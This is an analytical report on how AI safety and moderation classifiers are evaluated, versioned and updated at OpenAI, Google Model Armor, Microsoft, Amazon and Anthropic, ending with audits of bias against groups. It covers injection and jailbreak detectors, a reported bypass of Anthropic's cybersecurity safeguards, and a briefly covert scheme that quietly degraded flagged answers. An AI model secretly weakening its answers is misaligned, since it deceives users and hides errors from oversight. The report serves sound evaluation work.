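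| Category | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled production items also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Real traffic improved hate detection about twice as much as the synthetic text did, from a similar number of examples. The AUPRC for graphic violence dropped by almost half when the synthetic text was added. With only three runs, the drop could partly be chance, but it is a reason to check every category after a correction aimed at one.

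AUPRC on hate measures how well the model ranks hateful text above all other text, with every group pooled together, so a higher score does not establish that the bias shrank. Suppose the FPR falls from 4% to 3% on messages that mention gay men and from 2% to 1% on all others. Both groups get fewer false positives, but a harmless message that mentions gay men goes from being twice as likely as other harmless messages to be flagged to three times as likely. Bias can also shrink while the overall ranking score hardly moves, as happened at Jigsaw. OpenAI's table also lacks a control like the one Dixon and colleagues trained with random text, so part of the gain may have come from having more examples of hate.

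Markov and colleagues report that the templates reduced the bias only "to some degree". The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the sexual score. The 2026 document says the current model may have similar biases but gives no error rates by group, so customers have to rely on outside audits for those.

### The published figures by category

OpenAI gives an AUPRC for each of the current model's 13 categories. The document is from June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release on 26 September 2024 and don't include any data set published since. The right-hand column shows the results that Markov and colleagues reported for the 2022 model.

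| Category | AUPRC, current model (2024) | AUPRC, 2022 model |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| violence | 0.875 | 0.737 |
| sexual/minors | 0.872 | 0.764 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| harassment | 0.832 | 0.619 |
| self-harm/intent | 0.826 | – |
| violence/graphic | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| hate | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| illicit | 0.747 | – |
| illicit/violent | 0.725 | – |
| hate/threatening | 0.711 | 0.727 |
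| self-harm/instructions | 0.673 | – |
| harassment/threatening | 0.637 | – |

Both documents link to the same public test data, so the two columns are roughly comparable, though OpenAI must have added labels for the "illicit" categories, which cover advice on committing crimes and did not exist in 2022. Scores for harassment and graphic violence rose by more than 0.2 over the two years. Scores for hate, threatening hate and sexual content fell slightly, by amounts small enough to be noise, so the newer version apparently did no better on hate despite its much larger underlying model. Judging by the 2022 training data, the test is probably mostly in English, and OpenAI claims its largest gains in other languages.

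Comparing categories is less reliable because AUPRC depends on the base rate, which the document does not give for any category. Harassment/threatening may have the lowest figure partly because it is rare in the test data. The figures cover only text, although the endpoint also checks images for six of the categories.

A vendor's filter also tends to do best on data labelled under the vendor's own policy. In 2022, OpenAI's model beat Jigsaw's Perspective in every category of OpenAI's test set where both had scores, but Perspective won on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's data. A customer whose rules differ from OpenAI's should expect worse results than those in the table.

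An AUPRC also doesn't measure the errors at any particular threshold, including the thresholds behind the endpoint's own true-or-false flags, which OpenAI's guide does not list. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, includes a sample response in which a harassment/threatening score of 0.63 counts as a violation and a harassment score of 0.30 does not. Customers can't determine either threshold exactly from these scores.

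### The alias, the pinned version and the missing successor

Customers choose a model by naming it in each request. They can use the alias "omni-moderation-latest" or the pinned version "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which OpenAI calls a snapshot. In May 2026, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation, *omni-moderation*, listed only this snapshot and showed the alias pointing to it. Both names therefore led to the same model, and should until OpenAI releases a successor.

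OpenAI does not seem to have released a newer general moderation model yet. Its *Changelog* lists none up to 24 November 2026, almost 26 months after the current model's release. In June 2026, OpenAI began letting customers request moderation scores together with a generated answer, but the scores come from the existing model. On 16 November it released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, but this is a separate model available only to approved organizations.

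The lack of a changelog entry is fairly good evidence that the moderation model hasn't changed, because OpenAI records such changes for other products. In January 2026 it announced that a voice model's alias had moved to a newer snapshot, and named the older one for customers who wanted to keep it. It has also logged fixes to how its models read images. Still, a log can be incomplete, and OpenAI could change the thresholds behind its flags without releasing a new model.

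Public records suggest that customers who adopted OpenAI's current moderation model in 2024 have not yet needed to recalibrate their custom thresholds, though OpenAI's guide warns that they may have to. OpenAI may still be running the retraining loop internally, but it has not released a new general model since. Customers' scores have stayed stable, but the filter has not learned any slang that appeared after September 2024.

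Pinning protects a customer only until OpenAI retires the version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire the previous generation, including the pinned "text-moderation-007" and the aliases "text-moderation-stable" and "text-moderation-latest". All three stopped working on 27 October 2025. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In mid-November 2026, its list of planned retirements did not include the current moderation model. OpenAI built that model on GPT-4o, so it may replace the model soon, though it has not announced a replacement.

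### Whether thresholds carry over to a new model

OpenAI has also suggested that upgrades would require little recalibration. Its launch post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), described the new scores as calibrated and promised that they would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In its forum announcement, OpenAI told customers that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" on later ones.

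Calibration can fulfill only part of that promise. For example, two perfectly calibrated models could score the same 1,000 messages differently when 100 of them are violations. The old model gives 0.9 to 50 messages, including 45 violations, and about 0.06 to the other 950. The new model separates violations from other messages better. It gives 0.9 to 100 messages, including 90 violations, and about 0.01 to the other 900.

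| Threshold of 0.8 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 45% | 90% |
| FPR | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Precision stays the same, but the number of flags doubles, and so does the reviewers' work. A customer who chose 0.8 so that a team could handle 50 flags would need a new threshold, even though the new model is better in almost every respect. In practice, precision may change too, because scores calibrated on OpenAI's test data may not be calibrated on a customer's traffic, where the base rate is different.

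*Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, an unverified post on OpenAI's developer forum, is the only customer report at hand. The user adharbertwork described moving from "text-moderation-latest" to the current model while keeping custom thresholds. The old model had flagged around 10 items a day. The new one flagged about 1,000, almost half of the total, which would mean a rise from roughly 0.5% to 50% of items. Raising the thresholds did not help much. The post includes no texts, scores or threshold values, so readers cannot tell how many of the flags were wrong. The customer may also have been reading the endpoint's own true-or-false values, which a custom threshold does not affect. Another user replied that the new model's scores were on a different scale and that all old thresholds had to be set again.

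A user's comparison, posted below OpenAI's forum announcement, supports that reply, though it covers only one input. The harassment score rose from 0.46 with the old model to 0.89 with the new one, and the self-harm score rose about 80-fold while staying below 0.005. The score for graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18, so no single conversion factor could have translated the old thresholds into new ones. The user also found that requests without a model name still went to the old model, although the documentation listed the new one as the default. A customer who relied on the default could therefore have tested one model and used another.

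Both posts are about the move from the older, uncalibrated scores to calibrated ones, which OpenAI's promise never covered. Testing the promise would require two calibrated models, and OpenAI has released only one general calibrated model. Until it releases a second, planning around the guide's warning is safer.

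## Google Model Armor and dated filter versions

Google changed the filters in its Model Armor service at least eight times between January and mid-November 2026, whereas OpenAI has apparently left its general moderation model unchanged since 2024. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* date each change. Since May 2026, customers have been able to choose a numbered version of the filters, which gives them some control over when a change reaches them, but less than they might expect from numbered versions.

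Model Armor combines several filters. Its injection detector also checks for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its rules. Its moderation classifier, which Google calls the "responsible AI" filter, covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Other filters check for malicious links, sensitive data and child sexual abuse material.

### The update record for 2026

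| Date in 2026 | Change | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Google upgraded the injection detector | Those in Mumbai and Singapore |
| 26 March | Google fixed the moderation classifier and the malicious-link filter | No region named |
| 31 March | Google improved the injection detector | No region named |
| 25 May | Google introduced version choice and released v3, with a new injection model | Those who chose v3 or the Latest alias |
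| 16 and 22 June | v3 reached Mumbai and Toronto, then Singapore | Those who chose v3 or Latest there |
| 20 July | Google upgraded the moderation classifier | Those on v3, which kept its number |
| 18 September | v3 became Stable and v4 became Latest | Those on either alias, except in Seoul; Melbourne's Stable alias moved a week later |
| 9 October | Google improved injection detection in Workspace emails, documents and files | Those on v3 or later, on the US and EU multi-region endpoints |
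| 12 November | Google updated v4's injection detector | Those on v4, which kept its number |
| 17 December (planned) | Google retires v1 and v2 | Those pinned to either, except v1 in Seoul |

Google postponed two of these dates. On 3 August, it announced that the Stable alias would move to v3 on 31 August and that v1 and v2 would retire on 29 November. It delayed the move in an entry dated 2 September, two days after the move was due. When v3 became Stable on 18 September, Google postponed the retirement to 17 December. A customer who relied on the August notice would have attributed 18 days of an older version's decisions to v3.

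### How aliases and version numbers work

Customers keep their filter settings in a template, which can name a filter version by number or by alias (Latest, Stable or Legacy). According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, a new version starts as Latest. Google promotes it to Stable after testing, steady daily use and few customer problems, or sooner if a critical threat requires it. The previous Stable version then becomes Legacy and retires after 90 days. Templates that name no version use Stable.

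Google Cloud recommends the Stable alias for services that need unchanged filter behaviour, but the alias switches to a different filter version at each promotion. On 18 September, templates that used it switched to v3 automatically. On the US endpoint they went straight from v1 to v3, because Google never offered v2 there.

A customer can avoid that switch by pinning a template to a numbered version, but only until that version retires. After that, Model Armor screens the template's requests with the Stable version. A US customer still pinned to v1 on 17 December will therefore get v3, whether or not it has tested v3. Model Armor's responses name the version that screened each request and warn customers whose pinned version is due to retire. One passage in Google's guide implies that these warnings run throughout the 90 days, but another says they start 30 days before retirement.

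The model behind a version number can also change. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists the July upgrade of the moderation classifier under v3 and the November update of the injection detector under v4. A customer who tested v4 in October and pinned it has had a different injection detector since 12 November. The customer's logs may not show this, because the sample response in Google's guide contains a version number and a release date but no revision number.

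Both revisions came while the version was still Latest. Pinning a version after it becomes Stable is therefore probably safer, although v3 had been Stable for only two months by mid-November.

A customer who pins an old version also misses any later training Google has done on the injection detector. Google suggests trying Latest in a test environment, which lets a customer see the next version's decisions before they affect users. The version setting applies to the whole template, so one template can't combine v4's injection detector with v3's moderation classifier.

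### Changes outside the version scheme

The version setting does not affect the malicious-link filter or Sensitive Data Protection, the filter for personal and confidential data. If Google fixed the link filter again, as it did in March, even customers who had pinned a version would get the fix.

The Workspace upgrade of 9 October is harder to classify because it applies to v3 and later versions but isn't listed in the version history. A customer who pinned v3 after its promotion and uses Model Armor to screen emails could therefore see different results in October. The release note doesn't mention a setting for declining the upgrade.

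Model Armor's errors can also change when Google alters how text reaches a filter, even if the filter's model stays the same. Until 27 February, Model Armor skipped a request if the language the customer specified differed from the one it detected. It could therefore skip Spanish messages on a site that labelled all its traffic as English. Model Armor now evaluates those messages as English, the language the customer specified. The site may see flags on Spanish messages for the first time, some of them false alarms.

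In August, Google raised the amount of text that the injection detector and moderation classifier can screen to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. The injection detector's last limit in the release notes was 10,000 tokens, from July 2025. An injection near the end of a long report is now more likely to be screened, but so is harmless text that could set off a false alarm. Google Cloud doesn't link this change or the one in February to a filter version.

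### Different filters in different regions

Before 18 September, Stable meant v1 on the US endpoint and v2 on the EU endpoint. A company that used the default setting and served Americans from one and Europeans from the other ran two different filters, perhaps without knowing it. If its German messages drew more false alarms than its English ones, the filter version, rather than the language, could have been the cause. Scoring the same German messages on both endpoints would have helped show which was responsible.

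In the version table, v1 is still Stable in Seoul and is the only version available there. In Tokyo, v3 is Stable and v4 is Latest. Two templates with identical settings, one in each region, can therefore give different verdicts on the same message.

Customers in Seoul who require Google to process their data within the region can use only Model Armor's Sensitive Data Protection, not its injection detector, according to a Google Cloud release note from September. The same restriction applied in Melbourne until 24 September, when Google added the injection detector and the moderation classifier.

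Filters with the same version number may differ between regions. Google dates v1 to 30 January 2025 and lists it for Mumbai and Singapore, but upgraded the injection detector in those two regions on 30 January 2026. The release notes don't show whether other regions on v1 already had that upgrade.

### What "improved accuracy" tells a customer

Google Cloud gives no error rates in any Model Armor note from the launch in February 2025 to 21 October 2026, or in the version history up to mid-November. In most notes about the filters' models, it claims better detection, fewer false positives or both. In the 20 July note, for example, it promises better "detection accuracy" and a lower rate of false positives.

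Both of those claims can be true of an update that misses far more harmful messages. Suppose the example filter, which screens a million messages of which 5,000 are harmful, changes like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful messages missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,950 | 4,975 |
| Accuracy | 98.98% | 99.40% |

Accuracy rises and false positives halve, but the filter misses four times as many harmful messages. There is no evidence that Google made such a trade-off in July, though the wording of its note is consistent with one.

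A vendor can also make this trade without retraining, by raising the threshold. Lakera's *Container version* (2025), a release note for a competing filter, describes adjusting thresholds for "a reasonable TPR/FPR tradeoff", meaning a balance between recall and false positives. The note does not specify whether Lakera favoured higher recall or fewer false positives.

Some of Google's entries are more informative. On 31 March, Google reported improving the injection detector to reduce both false positives and false negatives (missed attacks). Moving a single threshold can't reduce both, so if the claim is correct, the detector must have become better at telling attacks from harmless text, at least on Google's tests.

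In the entry of 12 November, Google Cloud claims higher recall at a lower false positive rate for conversational messages. For jailbreaks, tool calls and indirect injections (those hidden in outside content such as a web page), it claims only higher recall. The false positive rate on tool calls may have risen or fallen, so customers who run agents have more reason to check it than those who run a simple chatbot.

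The first release of v4 included small changes to address false positives that customers had reported. Such reports probably give Google a one-sided picture, because people notice when a filter blocks their work but can miss a successful injection. Updates based on these reports may therefore tend to make the filter flag less. These updates also help most with the kinds of text that customers complained about, which may not resemble another customer's traffic.

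A customer can therefore learn from a typical entry which filter changed, when, and what Google meant to improve, but not how much the change will affect its own messages. If false alarms increase, the customer can switch to another of Model Armor's three confidence levels. Since 28 September, customers have also been able to write exclusion rules, a preview feature, to list words or patterns that should not trigger the injection detector or moderation classifier.

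### Microsoft's and Amazon's terms

Microsoft and Amazon sell comparable filters but give customers less control over updates.

| | Google Model Armor | Microsoft Content Safety and Prompt Shields | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers pin a version? | Yes, until 90 days after a newer version replaces it as Stable | No documented setting | No, but they can choose between two tiers |
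| How much notice do they get? | 90 days before a version retires, but none for the 2026 revisions within a version | No stated period | No apparent fixed period |
| Does the vendor publish error rates? | No | No | It advertises "up to 88% accuracy" on multimodal content |

Prompt Shields is the injection detector in Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filtering service. Its documentation page, *Prompt Shields*, offers no way to select a model version and promises no notice of changes. The page warns that the detector may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, but doesn't estimate how often. Microsoft's model catalogue lists *Azure AI Content Safety* as "Version: 1", which appears to refer to the whole service rather than a particular classifier.

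The classifiers behind that label do change. Microsoft says in *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025) that it regularly adds defences as new types of attack appear. It announces new features, such as the 2024 preview of Prompt Shields, on a page called *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*.

Vendors may retrain models without such an announcement. According to a reply in *updates to content filtering*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft has no public changelog for the classifiers in its Azure OpenAI content filter and can adjust them without changing the version of the API, the interface through which customers' software calls the service. The reply is not official documentation, but it is consistent with the gaps in Microsoft's own pages. The reply also says that customers have been able to choose a filter configuration for each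 request since February 2025. This helps them compare two settings, but not an old model with its replacement.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two tiers for its content filters and "denied topics", which are subjects that a customer wants its chatbot to avoid. According to AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the default Classic tier kept the existing behaviour when AWS introduced the tiers in June 2025, and customers had to switch on the new Standard tier themselves. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the choice as a way for customers to control when they adopt new capabilities.

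However, choosing a tier does not pin a filter version. By November 2025, AWS had improved how the Standard tier handles programming-related content without renaming the tier, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Customers can subscribe to a feed of changes to that guide, but the feed does not guarantee advance notice. The Standard tier also requires customers to let AWS process requests in more than one region, so those who must keep data in one region may have to stay on the Classic tier.

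*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) promises better detection in AWS's Standard tier but gives no figures. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* claims "up to 88% accuracy" in detecting harmful multimodal content, such as images combined with text. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter with 88% accuracy could have 98% recall and a 22% FPR, or 78% recall and a 2% FPR. If 0.5% of content were harmful, about 2% of the first filter's flags would be correct, compared with about 16% of the second's.

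## Anthropic's biology classifier for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic builds a biology filter into its model Claude Fable 5, and most customers can't adjust it or switch it off. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes such safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. Anthropic launched the filter in June 2026 with a very broad setting and narrowed it in August, reporting that it now triggers about 85% less often. Customers can't tell from that figure alone whether the filter still catches dangerous requests.

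### The broad setting at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted organizations. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and the development of frontier AI.

When one of these classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers keep running and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Developers who use the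 API get a refusal for flagged requests unless they set up a fallback themselves.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so users can trigger a fallback without mentioning biology themselves. If the flagged text stays in the conversation, switching back to Fable 5 may trigger another fallback.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains why the company wanted a new biology classifier. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of generalist biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic already ran a narrower classifier for weapons-related requests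 on its recent models, and it added the new one alongside it. Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner.

Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology queries at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach, which it also applied to cybersecurity, a "safety margin". The classifier flags requests that are probably harmless, because some harmful ones may look like them.

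The cost formula from *Safety-Flag* shows when such a margin makes sense. If one biology request in a million were dangerous, and missing it did as much damage as a million false alarms, raising recall by five percentage points would justify raising the FPR by almost five points.

### What outsiders measured

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test of the launch setting, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The test recorded these blocks for Fable 5:

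| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless questions, a false positive rate of 36%. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% is an average over eight subjects with equal numbers of questions, a mix that no real service has. The rate was 71% across high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the overall pattern across subjects is too strong to be chance.

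Companies that rank AI models encountered the same filter, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters must have flagged at least 37.6% of the test.

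Fallback rates were much lower on broader tests. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. These figures are consistent with a filter that blocks nearly all biology, because such a filter hardly affects people who never ask about it. A customer therefore needs the rate for its own mix of subjects.

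Users still complained about over-blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a running joke and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. One possible explanation comes from the exam-question test, in which flagged questions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced an error instead of a fallback. One such error can halt a larger job that several agents share. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

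### The safeguards that users could not see

The biology filter notified users when it intervened, but the safeguard against frontier AI development originally did not. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted Anthropic's disclosure that Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests, but that Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

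Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that critics argued a tool should either carry out a request or openly refuse it. By the next day, Anthropic had apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

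Hidden safeguards also prevent customers from counting false positives, because they can't distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one. Customers can at least count visible refusals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each API refusal includes the policy area, so developers can separate biology blocks from cybersecurity blocks in their logs.

### The coding classifier added in July

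Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls on them. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, added in response to a report that researchers had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

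For this update, Anthropic published a detection rate for one technique but no false positive rate. Five weeks later, it published a figure for how much the biology update reduced interventions, but none for recall.

### How the August update moved the boundary

Anthropic began by rewriting the biology classifier's "constitution", a set of rules that separates allowed content from content the filter should flag. The new rules describe harmless uses in more detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the rules, Anthropic used them to create new training data and retrained the classifier.

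| Requests that Fable 5 should now usually answer | Requests that mostly still fall back |
|---|---|
| Interpreting lab results | Virology |
| Understanding symptoms | Toxicology |
| Learning biology | Drug and molecular design |
| Many clinical tasks for healthcare staff | Other professional biology research with possible harmful uses |

The right-hand column covers work that can serve medicine or weapons. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

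Anthropic says it moved the classifier's boundary to let more requests through, and that the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones. Moving the boundary can lower recall, as raising a threshold does. The published figure combines the effects of both changes.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on how Anthropic defines an error. A virologist working on a vaccine may have good intentions, but under Anthropic's policy the fallback is correct because the same request could help someone else build a weapon. A laboratory that counts its own legitimate requests as harmless will therefore find a much higher FPR than Anthropic would. It can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organizations looser biology safeguards.

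### What an 85% reduction leaves out

Anthropic reports that, in its own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, and that 100 requests in the same traffic should have triggered one under Anthropic's policy. The old filter caught 95 of them. All three outcomes below fit the reported reduction:

| | Fallbacks | Correct flags | False positives | Recall | Precision |
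|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 95 | 905 | 95% | 9.5% |
| After, if only false positives fell | 150 | 95 | 55 | 95% | 63% |
| After, if some correct flags fell too | 150 | 60 | 90 | 60% | 40% |
| After, if both fell by 85% | 150 | 14 | 136 | 14% | 9% |

The best case requires at least 850 of the original 1,000 fallbacks to have been false positives. That is plausible, because the launch filter blocked school biology and people probably ask about symptoms far more often than about virology. The worst case is unlikely, because Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous research requests, though "generally" could mean 99% or 80%.

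A count of fallbacks is even less informative about the requests that matter most. If only two of the 1,000 came from people trying to build a weapon, and a new version missed both, the reduction would be 85.2% instead of 85%. Anthropic's older weapons classifier might still stop those requests, but no one could tell from the fallback count whether it did.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the biology classifier's recall, before or after the update. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, has separate sections on the coverage and robustness of its cybersecurity safeguards, but none for biology. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. No comparable outside test of the August biology classifier seems to be public.

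Anyone could rerun the 120 exam questions to see how far false positives have fallen. Estimating recall would require running both versions of the classifier on the same labelled set of dangerous requests. Anthropic has good reason to keep such a set private, but it could publish the two rates or let a government body measure them.

The reduction also applies only to biology. If biology caused 40% of a customer's fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by 34%. A programmer whose fallbacks all concern cybersecurity would see no change. The number of fallbacks could rise again if people who had stopped asking Fable 5 about biology started again.

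A low count can also mean that a filter isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that before Fable 5, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers screened no traffic from the platforms where contractors rated its models. The setting that caused this turned off logging as well as blocking, so no one could have found the gap from the logs.

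False positives can cost customers money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. Its stated reasons are that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't give the rates in that explanation.

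### Different filters under one model name

Anthropic released the new biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August. It listed Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, which also sell Fable 5, as "to follow". Its help page still listed them that way after Anthropic added information about September, so either the rollout took more than three weeks or Anthropic had not updated that part of the page.

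During the wait, two companies could send the same question about a blood test to the same model and get different results. A company that tested Fable 5 on Anthropic's platform and then deployed it through a reseller would have tested a different filter from the one it deployed. Google's filters also differ between regions, but Google's customers can at least see a version number.

At launch, Anthropic offered developers automatic fallback, which sends a refused request to another model, only on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS. Customers of the other resellers had to write their own code to do this.

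Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to its system card. The 85% drop in interventions on medical and biology questions that Axios reported that day was therefore probably the August reduction. Treating it as a second reduction would imply that fallbacks had fallen by almost 98% since launch.

The cybersecurity filter did change with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Because part of the reduction comes from this policy change, a customer can't tell from the figure how much better the classifier has become at applying a given rule.

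Customers can also encounter a similar biology filter when they upgrade from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 does not switch to another model for biology questions, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A toxicology laboratory that upgrades may find that many of its questions are sent back to Opus 5.

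## Audits of commercial filters for bias against groups

Vendors rarely break down their published accuracy figures by group, so most evidence on whether filters treat groups equally comes from outsiders, who run labelled texts through a filter and count its mistakes. Four such audits appeared in 2025. All four found that commercial filters rely too much on particular words, but two reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI.

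### Error rates on four data sets

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries between March and August 2024 to five services: Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The last three are separate products from Bedrock Guardrails, Model Armor and Azure AI Content Safety, so their results do not apply to those filters.

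The researchers used four collections of English texts labelled as hateful or harmless. Civil Comments contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. For example, one ToxiGen sentence links people's worth to the melanin in their skin. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

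Each cell below gives the FPR, followed by the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
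| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Amazon and OpenAI did best overall, but OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is doubtful. The paper also reports that OpenAI's accuracy there was 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful text, given that half the test set is hateful. OpenAI was the best of the five at catching this kind of hate if the 33.2% figure is correct, but third if the rate was 54%.

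Some of these errors are due to thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, the second-best result, yet it missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences. With a lower threshold, it would have caught many of them.

To compare groups, the researchers built a separate test set for each one, with half the texts about that group and half drawn at random from the whole collection. They then measured how often a hateful text outscored a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The results on ToxiGen were:

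| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Female | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latinx | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslim | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

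Google's filter did no better than guessing on texts about Jewish, Muslim and disabled people. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people from the ToxiGen dataset, although half of the 400 were harmless.

A group's ranking can change with the dataset. OpenAI's service had its lowest result for texts about LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments (72%), but its highest for the same group on HateXplain (95%). A low result also doesn't show which kind of error the service made, because it can come from high scores on harmless texts or low scores on hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that the services over-moderated texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latinx people, but their tables do not give FPR and recall for each group.

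### Swapping only the group's name

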